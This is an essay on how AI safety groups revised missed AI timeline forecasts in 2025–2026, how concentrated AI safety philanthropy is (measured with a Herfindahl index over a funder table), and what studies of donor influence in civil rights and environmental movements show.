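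AI may soon make forecasting much cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A small nonprofit could use one to check its timeline without asking a colleague or a donor. But nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. AI safety organizations face that kind of question whenever they estimate whether a pause or a new law would make a catastrophe less likely.

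## Organizational records after missed forecasts

A score shows how far a forecast missed, but not what the forecasters did about it. A new date proves little by itself, since both Jensen's sect in Missoula and the AI Futures Project announced new dates after events contradicted the old ones. Four questions help to tell revision, in which evidence changes a belief, from rationalization, in which a group looks for reasons to keep it:

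1. Did the group say beforehand what would happen and when, clearly enough that it could turn out wrong?
2. Did anyone compare the forecast with events and publish the result?
3. Did the group name the assumption that had misled it?
4. Did its probabilities or plans change afterwards?

Neal Chase, Jensen's deputy, gave exact dates and then claimed a perfect record, so being specific is not enough. Changed plans are not enough either, because a group may change them for reasons unrelated to the miss. The questions also apply when events arrive sooner than forecast, though a group that warns of danger can then present its error as proof that it was right to worry.

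### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to build a superintelligent AI. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected Yudkowsky's early predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that world-changing nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first. By Garfinkel's account, this expectation was a large part of why the institute was founded.

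In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute started work on Flare, a programming language for building the AI, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky still thought a very small team of brilliant people at the institute might succeed.

These forecasts were specific and much too early. Garfinkel knew of no occasion on which Yudkowsky had publicly taken the misses into account. Yudkowsky did disavow everything he wrote before 2003, but in his account of those years he mainly explains why he was slow to see how hard and how important it would be to make AI safe. That was a serious admission about the institute's central purpose, and it explains why the plan was dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the dates were wrong.

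Garfinkel also criticizes what Yudkowsky said in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team finding a few deep insights and writing a program on modest hardware, which would then rewrite itself and quickly become enormously powerful. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and Garfinkel thinks events have supported Hanson's view, though Hanson had also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel's verdict needs some revision after 2026, because AI now speeds up AI research, which is the feedback Yudkowsky expected, although this is happening at companies with vast data centres.

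Garfinkel says he deliberately chose bad predictions for the list, and he warned that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also put the chance that he would want to correct something in the post at about 50%. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that people who make large claims in a new field will have mixed records. Cautious people have cleaner records partly because they have said less. Ngo also thought that effective altruists' move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything on the list. That argument seems weak, because people who read, hire and fund one another can adopt the same views without being right.

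Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, explained why the probabilities matter to a funder. Preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one possible future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in half of them if the figure is 50%.

Ngo answered that nobody should take Yudkowsky's numbers literally. Suppose Yudkowsky gives his main claims a 90% chance and Ngo gives them 10%. A reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then average it with Ngo's, giving 30% of the weight to the halved figure and 70% to Ngo's. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which is twice Ngo's figure. Accepting Yudkowsky's 90% would make it nine times Ngo's figure.

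Garfinkel's list is a reason to distrust the next date Yudkowsky predicts, but it cannot show that the arguments for AI risk are wrong, because Garfinkel mostly did not address them.

MIRI has since changed course at least twice. In December 2020 it announced that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), a press article copied on a blog, quotes MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. According to WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, people who share his view think that machine learning, the method behind ChatGPT, has made alignment harder. That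 may help explain why the research failed, since MIRI did not anticipate machine learning in much of its early technical work.

MIRI at first expected AI far too early, and later came to believe that AI would arrive before its research could be finished. It deserves credit for publicly giving up a research programme, which few groups do. But Yudkowsky now declines to give dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether he has become better at predicting when AI will arrive.

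### The AI Futures Project moves its dates both ways

The AI Futures Project is easier to judge because it publishes numerical forecasts. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought that year was the most likely and changing it would have been annoying.

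In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* distinguishing their modal year from their medians. The team published a new model with longer timelines in December, and some press reports treated this as a retreat. The team responded in January 2026 by clarifying how its forecasts had changed.

The 2028 median was public from the start, so the clarification was not an excuse invented afterwards. The forecasts did move later, but anyone who measured the change from 2027 instead of 2028 exaggerated it. The table shows the team's medians for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone should come before an intelligence explosion, yet by December Kokotajlo did not expect it until late 2029.

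| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None yet |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None yet |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave their reasons for the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. The length of coding task that AI could manage was doubling more quickly, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of a person's work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at 4 months, that threefold cut saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months. So roughly a third of his 18-month revision may rest on his impression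 of one model, which is harder to check than a measured trend.

#### The confident August update

By August the team preferred another method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version that Lifland and colleagues describe, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed and that an Automated Coder would mean 20 times normal speed. The gain over normal speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The fuller model gave an earlier date.

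Surveys of Anthropic's employees had suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In the simple version, this deference and the other adjustments together moved the date about six months later. Respect for colleagues made the boldest forecaster more cautious and his forecast worse, although people usually worry that members of a close-knit group will push each other towards extreme views.

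Other sensible habits had the same effect. Lifland had long set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August he and his colleagues wrote that he was glad he had. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead thought was too confident and lowered to 60%. Both men assumed that unknown problems would mostly cause delay.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods gave him similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weak evidence. The team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs to confirm its existing views.

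The August update also changed what the team was forecasting. The team said it had never been clear whether it was predicting when AI milestones would happen or when they would happen if nothing slowed progress down. From then on, it would predict only the fastest technically feasible course. This is a reasonable choice, and the team announced it in advance. But if governments do slow AI down, the forecasts will become almost impossible to score, because the team could attribute any delay to the slowdown.

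#### The miss in November

Less than three months later, METR's report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up, which even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. All of the November update's authors then moved their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. This was a large change for Lifland, whose median in August for the Automated Coder alone had been January 2030.

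The team publicly acknowledged the miss within days of METR's report and asked readers to correct any mistakes. It examined several possible faults in its inputs and model but could not firmly establish the cause. The team was honest about this, but a forecaster who does not know why a model failed has limited grounds for trusting the repaired version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

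According to public numbers reported by 凤凰网, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the team's factor of 1.7. But METR also tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, which gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. At 1.1, the same arithmetic gives a factor of 1.08, and the August model would hardly have missed.

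The doubling in the speed of progress alarmed people so much because it suggests that AI is speeding up researchers' work by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates this larger speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' work and the computing power to test ideas. If these two inputs matter equally, speeding up algorithms by a factor of two to three takes four to nine times as much research work. Keeping up that pace takes still more as easy ideas run out, so Cotra guesses that AI is making researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12 times.

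Cotra now works at METR but did not see the full report. She thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her post. The same people deferred to one another in August, so timeline revisions by all four are not four independent pieces of evidence.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that computing power for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up, since METR had ruled out only computing power for training as a major cause. He adds that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon master every other field, where it may need data that is slow to collect. The second objection seems stronger, though it applies much less to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher than to the forecast of AI that beats top experts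 at everything.

### GPT-5 and the charge of crying wolf

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 also embarrassed the wider field. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model made him feel useless. It set benchmark records, but it had bugs, and many users thought it worse than its predecessor for everyday work. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

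The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had already made a milder version of this charge. He described a "crying wolf problem": companies keep releasing new systems, the world does not end, and people start to discount the warnings. This is a fair account of how audiences react, but many of the supposed false alarms either were not predictions or cannot be judged yet. The 2023 letter asking for a pause did not say that existing models would kill anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, said that year that AI might surpass people within five to 20 years, so nobody can show he was wrong until 2043. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* reports that Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in 2025 that AI that could escape human control was two years away, and those two years are not up.

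This defence can go too far. Yudkowsky's predictions for 2010 were specific, apocalyptic and false. Some advocates have also proposed strict rules for models above a certain size, arguing that they might be catastrophic, and later models of that size caused no catastrophe. Guarding against a small chance of disaster is different from predicting one, but people who hear only the alarming part understandably confuse the two.

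After the GPT-5 release, a journalist for *MIT Technology Review* interviewed 20 people who work on or advocate AI safety. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces the interviews, reports that they remained committed to the cause, though most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, said, "Thank God we have more time." Kokotajlo complained that policy was getting worse and called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

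The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that human-level AI would be an enormous problem even if it were 30 years away. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a missed date refutes the danger, but it is less useful to an organization deciding what to do, because a group with 30 years can train students and start slow research that would be pointless if it had only three years. The interviews are also weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the journalist approached some of the movement's biggest names, who were unlikely to include anyone who had quietly lost interest.

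Greenblatt (2025) gave a more precise account within two weeks of the release, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Before 2025, he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year. He thought that by August AI might complete eight-hour coding tasks half the time, but it had not reached that level. Although progress had disappointed him, it was about 50% faster than in the past, with the length of task AI could manage still doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically.

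In the same post, which Redwood Research also published, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He considered the argument that steady progress had made automation by 2033 more likely, but decided that it was outweighed by the fact that the expected acceleration had not occurred. He had stated his expectations, compared them with the data and changed his probabilities, as a careful forecaster should, but within a year the revision appeared to have been in the wrong direction.

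In 2026 coding agents became far more useful and popular, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in April, August and November. METR estimated that an acceleration began in October 2025, two months after the release that Sacks and Krishnan took as proof that the doomers were wrong. They had judged forecasts with years left to run by a single product, and some of the people they criticized made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

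### Forecasters who expected too little

Greenblatt later identified a specific error. Some programming tasks are long but easy to check, such as rewriting a program so that it passes the same tests. He had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind about four times as long as those it could manage in METR's test set. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the actual ratio at about 20 and says that more than 100 is plausible. If the length of task AI can manage doubles every four months, a fivefold error equals about nine months of progress. Greenblatt also pointed readers to the earlier predictions where his mistake was easy to see.

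Todd's forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. He recalled that many readers had accused him of repeating AI company leaders' hype in his March 2025 article. By November 2026, admissions of mistaken forecasts were common enough to make headlines. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had warned that AI might take over within six to 12 months and had called for a pause.

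Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thought people should have made many of these changes months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. He also thought some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The AI Futures Project's record slightly supports his first complaint. Good forecasters who can predict which way they will next change their forecast should change it immediately. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that they were reacting too slowly.

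Like Jensen's religious followers, forecasters keep the central belief and blame a faulty calculation, and a forecast that assumes no slowdown gives them a ready excuse if it fails. But forecasters have also had to explain developments that came ahead of schedule, and have published rival dates two years apart, which the Missoula leaders never did. Chase treated the 1993 bombing as a triumph, whereas Ladish was relieved when the danger seemed to recede, and Kokotajlo wrote in November that the new forecast left him frightened, sad and angry. People who hope to be wrong have less reason to explain away good news, although their jobs and reputations may still give them some.

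There is less evidence that organizations changed their plans. The AI Futures Project called a pause incredibly urgent in November, but it had already published proposals for an international agreement and for domestic regulation, so the forecast changed how urgently it called for action more than what it called for. Greenblatt's and Todd's admissions concern their own forecasts and do not cover whether Redwood Research or 80,000 Hours did anything differently as a result. It is also early, since a nonprofit that learned in November that it might have one year instead of four could not have hired a new team by December.

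Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there will be time after 2027, but also if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. A nonprofit would fail this standard if it spent all its reserves on a campaign for 2027, or if it started a ten-year research programme and did nothing else.

Organizations can prepare by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a change. Anthropic's safety policy does this for the speed of research. Its threshold is met if capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

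## Grant records and the concentration of money

A nonprofit that wants to change its plans after a missed forecast needs someone to fund the new ones. AI safety groups have more grantmakers to ask than they had two years ago, but one still gives more than all the others combined. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen grantmakers and estimates what each gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. Manifund, a website where people publicly propose projects for donors to fund, is one of the thirteen.

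| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
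| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where donors split the cost of grants | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
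| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Public funding website | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

The sums were much smaller until recently. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund organized $41 million of giving that year, about a quarter as much, but its 2026 total is about 6% of Coefficient's.

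Coefficient's growth is based partly on a forecast. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking explained in the same post that AI timelines had shortened and that many new donors might arrive, so organizations should be ready to use their money. If advanced AI and the new donors both arrive later than expected, some groups will have hired staff whom nobody wants to keep paying, but waiting would have made the money too late to be much use if AI came soon.

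### The Herfindahl index

Coefficient's share of the 2025 total is 409/566, or about 72%. That figure says nothing about how the other 28% is divided, which matters to a group looking for a second funder. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of every funder's squared share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share, so large shares count for much more than small ones. It is 1 if one funder gives everything, and 1/13, or about 0.08, if thirteen funders give equal amounts.

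For 2025, Coefficient contributes 0.722², or 0.522. Longview adds 0.011, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 0.004, Macroscopic 0.003, and the other four funders with money in the table about 0.001 combined. The index is therefore 0.54. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, here fewer than two.

For 2026, Coefficient's expected share is 54%, which contributes 0.292 to the concentration index. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012, Macroscopic and Astralis 0.003 each, and all other funders 0.002 combined. The index falls to 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders.

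Although Coefficient expects to more than double its giving, the index falls because the other funders expect to give over five times as much as before. Some of that increase is doubtful. The table overstates Astralis's increase in 2026 because it has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which reported deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The larger doubt is about the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June that it was finalizing over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work to help society withstand AI's risks, but had not published a list of them by November. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62% and the index would be 0.42.

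An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) also observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. AI's recent prominence had not yet brought in much money from newcomers to the field.

### Counting donors instead of funds

In 2026 Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, put money into Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. A group with grants from all three therefore has funders that share a donor.

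The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has no large fortune of its own, collects applications and recruits people to evaluate them on behalf of donors. Its main donor has always been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The Future of Life Institute joined him for a round in 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), but the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names only Tallinn. In the main round for 2026, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million, which is 46% of their combined total.

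Oliver Habryka (2026) listed the likely donors to the platform's first round in *Lightcone Commons*. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, and Moskovitz about $5 million. For Coefficient, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that around $1 billion for AI would come from Good Ventures, the foundation Tuna and Moskovitz started.

These add up to about $1,034 million for Moskovitz and Tuna, or 56% of the expected total for 2026, compared with 54% for Coefficient alone. Tallinn's total is about $44 million, or 2.4%. The index rises from 0.33 to about 0.35. Lightcone Commons now expects to give out $45 million, roughly $20 million more than the donors on Habryka's list had offered, and has not publicly said who is paying the difference. Even if Moskovitz paid all of it, his and Tuna's share would rise by only about one percentage point.

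The recount therefore makes little difference to the field as a whole, but it matters much more to individual grantees, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund used to be an obvious source of money other than Moskovitz. The fund lists Tallinn's and Moskovitz's contributions to each 2026 grant separately. Epoch AI, which studies AI trends and already receives large grants from Coefficient, got $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz, so about 84% of its grant from the fund came from a donor it already had. The AI Futures Project got $1.3 million, all of it from Tallinn.

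Funds that share a single donor can still make different choices. On Lightcone Commons, donors rank the projects they want to support, or rank evaluators and let them choose. When two donors want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, a $90,000 project that both want costs Tallinn $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. No donor can block another's grant. A project that Coefficient's staff turned down could still receive Moskovitz's money if an evaluator he trusts likes it.

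But separate evaluators do not protect grantees if the donor's fortune shrinks or he loses interest in AI safety, since all three funds would then lose money at once. The evaluators also overlap. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz both evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026, so an applicant who failed to convince them at the first fund may be evaluated by them again at the second.

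Counting by donor can also make the field look less concentrated. Longview and Astralis each pool money from many people, and some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this outside money more than doubled in 2025.

The number of donors may soon grow much faster than the number of people who advise them. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that planned share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Most of that would go to other causes, but even a small part would greatly change AI safety funding. He expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. If hundreds of Anthropic employees gave through Coefficient, a count by donor would show funding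 spread across many people, even though the same staff recommended most of the grants. The donors' wealth would also rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

### Faults in the records

Much of the giving by Coefficient, the largest funder, is missing from its public database. By November the database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two Coefficient funds that Manifund counts. Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is not in the database. Old entries also change. The 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks.

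That fund covers catastrophic risks in general, but Manifund counts all of it as AI safety. Coefficient's own 2025 figure is $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). Using $351 million instead of $409 million lowers Coefficient's share to 69% and the index to 0.50.

It is also unclear whether the $1 billion for 2026 includes biosecurity. In a spring hiring notice, Coefficient Giving (2026) said it would allocate around $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risk. Muehlhauser described a similar sum as AI grantmaking alone. By September the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, and it counted more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. The September statement is the most recent and the clearest, so Manifund's figure is probably about right, or slightly low. If $150 million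 of that figure did belong to biosecurity, Coefficient's share would be 50% and the index 0.29.

A commitment can also cover several years. Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years and promised Redwood Research more than $70 million over two. Epoch AI's *Support us*, which lists the group's larger donations, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million. Coefficient presumably counts the whole $68 million in 2026. The money that groups have to spend this year may therefore be less concentrated than the money promised.

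Regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to others who choose the grants, leads to double counting. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, and anything it passes on is counted in the table again under BlueDot's name. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million in grants through Manifund's website between January and November 2026, nearly 40% of the total Manifund recorded in those months. Removing the duplicates would raise Coefficient's share slightly, because they add to the other funders' totals.

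The 2026 column contains expected grants, and such expectations have proved both too low and too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main round but distributed more than twice the upper figure. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that funding seems never to have materialized. Manifund's estimate for Longview relies on a $200 million target that Longview has since removed from its website. The estimate in the earlier bulletin was about $354 million for the year, which is double the growth in Longview's running total from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June.

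Manifund's larger database, Trace, covers $3.5 billion of grants from more than 800 funders, but it is not an independent check on the bulletin. Manifund says it fills gaps with its own best guesses and uses AI, which may make mistakes, for most of the sorting by cause. Itemized grants make up only 9% of the total for the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

AI safety philanthropy still looks unevenly spread after each of these corrections. With the changes calculated here, the index stays between 0.50 and 0.54 for 2025 and between 0.29 and 0.42 for 2026. The conclusion that it falls is also fairly safe, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what the OpenAI Foundation actually does.

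### Money outside the table

Some smaller grantmakers are missing, but adding them would hardly change the index. The Future of Life Institute made $7.1 million of grants in 2025, slightly more than Manifund. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million in grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* shows that Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences also paid into it.

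The larger omissions from grant records are government institutes and AI companies' own safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pay for their own researchers and computing power. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of over £27 million with companies and foundations, but nobody has published how much each contributed. NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, but this is difficult to compare with cash.

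The table is a reasonable guide to a nonprofit's options, since a nonprofit cannot apply for Anthropic's internal research budget, but it doesn't reliably show who decides what AI safety research gets done. If, hypothetically, companies and governments together spent as much on safety in 2026 as all philanthropists, Coefficient's share of the total would fall from 54% to 27%. Researchers might then have more employers to choose from, though many would be the companies whose products they study.

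### A concentrated field and a dependent organization

The index describes a whole field, so it cannot show how much any one group relies on its largest donor. For example, two hypothetical nonprofits each spend $2 million a year. Group A gets $1.8 million from the field's largest donor and $200,000 from one other. Group B gets $600,000 from the same large donor, and $500,000, $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000 from four others.

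The index is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, for A's budget and about 0.23 for B's. If the large donor stops giving, A has enough new money for about five weeks of its usual work, while B has enough for more than eight months. Both work in the same field, so the field's concentration is the same for each. A would be just as dependent in a field with a hundred equal donors if only two of them funded it.

B may be less secure than it looks. If its $500,000 grant comes from a fund that gets half its money from the large donor, that donor supplies $850,000 of B's budget, directly and through the fund. This is 43% of the budget, compared with the 30% the donor gives directly.

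Published lists of supporters rarely show what share of the money each donor gave. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters. A single donor could still have given 90% of the money, though having three principal supporters suggests more independence than having one. Reserves also matter, because a group with two years of savings has time to look for a new donor if it loses one.

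AI safety organizations have difficulty diversifying their funding. Muehlhauser wrote that some groups Coefficient Giving thinks well of still have funding gaps because they want other funders, and that money from elsewhere is scarcer. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) asked new donors to join. Longview Philanthropy is closing a fund that had over 2,000 individual donors and was partly for groups that needed to demonstrate their independence from major funders and the AI industry.

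## Studies of donor influence in other movements and sciences

Grant records show how much influence a donor could have over a field, but not how the donor uses it. Scholars have studied that question for decades in civil rights, environmental campaigning and medical research. Much of their work draws on resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organization's conduct depends heavily on whoever controls the resources it needs to survive, such as money.

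An organization is most dependent on a supplier when it badly needs what the supplier provides, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and few others could provide it. A nonprofit that gets 90% of its budget from one foundation is therefore less dependent on that foundation if other funders would gladly take over. A foundation that wants to spend a lot of money quickly in a field with few competent groups also depends on those groups, which gives them some room to bargain.

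### Four mechanisms

People use "donor influence" for at least four different processes, and each calls for different evidence.

| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The donor funds groups that already agree with it, and the others stay small or close | The groups' aims before their first grant |
| Drift | A group moves towards the work the donor pays for | The same group's plans before and after the grant |
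| Self-censorship | A group drops an idea because it expects the donor to dislike it | Drafts, private letters and interviews |
| Exit | The donor leaves or runs short of money, and the work stops | Budgets and projects after the last grant |

A list of grants doesn't show whether a donor influenced which groups survived (selection) or what those groups worked on (drift). Suppose five AI safety groups do quick projects and five do slow ones, and the main donor expects dangerous AI soon and pays only for quick work. Ten years later, every surviving group does quick projects, but the list doesn't show whether the other five closed or switched. A donor who expected dangerous AI much later could leave only groups that do slow projects. In either case, the field would be badly prepared if the donor's timeline was wrong.

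### Civil rights money followed the protests

In the 1970s the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that professional organizations with outside funding accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in 1986 by comparing newspaper reports of civil rights events with funding records. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, reports that they found Black protest grew before the money came. Donors favoured moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, when disruption had already declined.

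Herbert Haines reported a related pattern in 1984. Outside funding for moderate Black organizations rose between 1950 and 1970, and he concluded that the militancy of radical Black groups had helped increase it.

The influence of these donors was mostly selection, because they backed a change that was already under way and gave its moderate wing more money. The evidence of drift is mixed. Jenkins and Eckert thought the money had made organizations more moderate, but it did not seem to distract the movement from the more militant "Black power" agenda. Some donors also gave to known militants, apparently because they wanted to support them.

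Moderation was sometimes a donor's stated policy. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) quotes Paul Ylvisaker, a central figure in the Ford Foundation's grantmaking in the 1960s, who advised staff to "search for consensus in approach and resolution". Dobson's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2014) is more favorable to the few foundations that funded the movement's leading organizations, and calls their support courageous, though modest in size.

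Donors in other fields have also preferred safe recipients. In *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues (2017) examined grants to American environmental groups between 1961 and 2000. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients, and foundations favoured older groups and those that avoided protest. The sociologist Sada Aksartova found a similar pattern in peace funding, where most of the money went to elite organizations doing research and education (described in McGarry 2003). The simplest explanation for both patterns is that donors chose groups that were already like this, although some groups may have given up protest to qualify.

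Foundations seem to have had a larger effect on American women's groups. *Foundations of feminism* (2007) argues that they helped turn women's organizations from service providers into groups that made demands on government. By funding separate groups for battered women, lesbians and others, foundations also made it harder for women to unite.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

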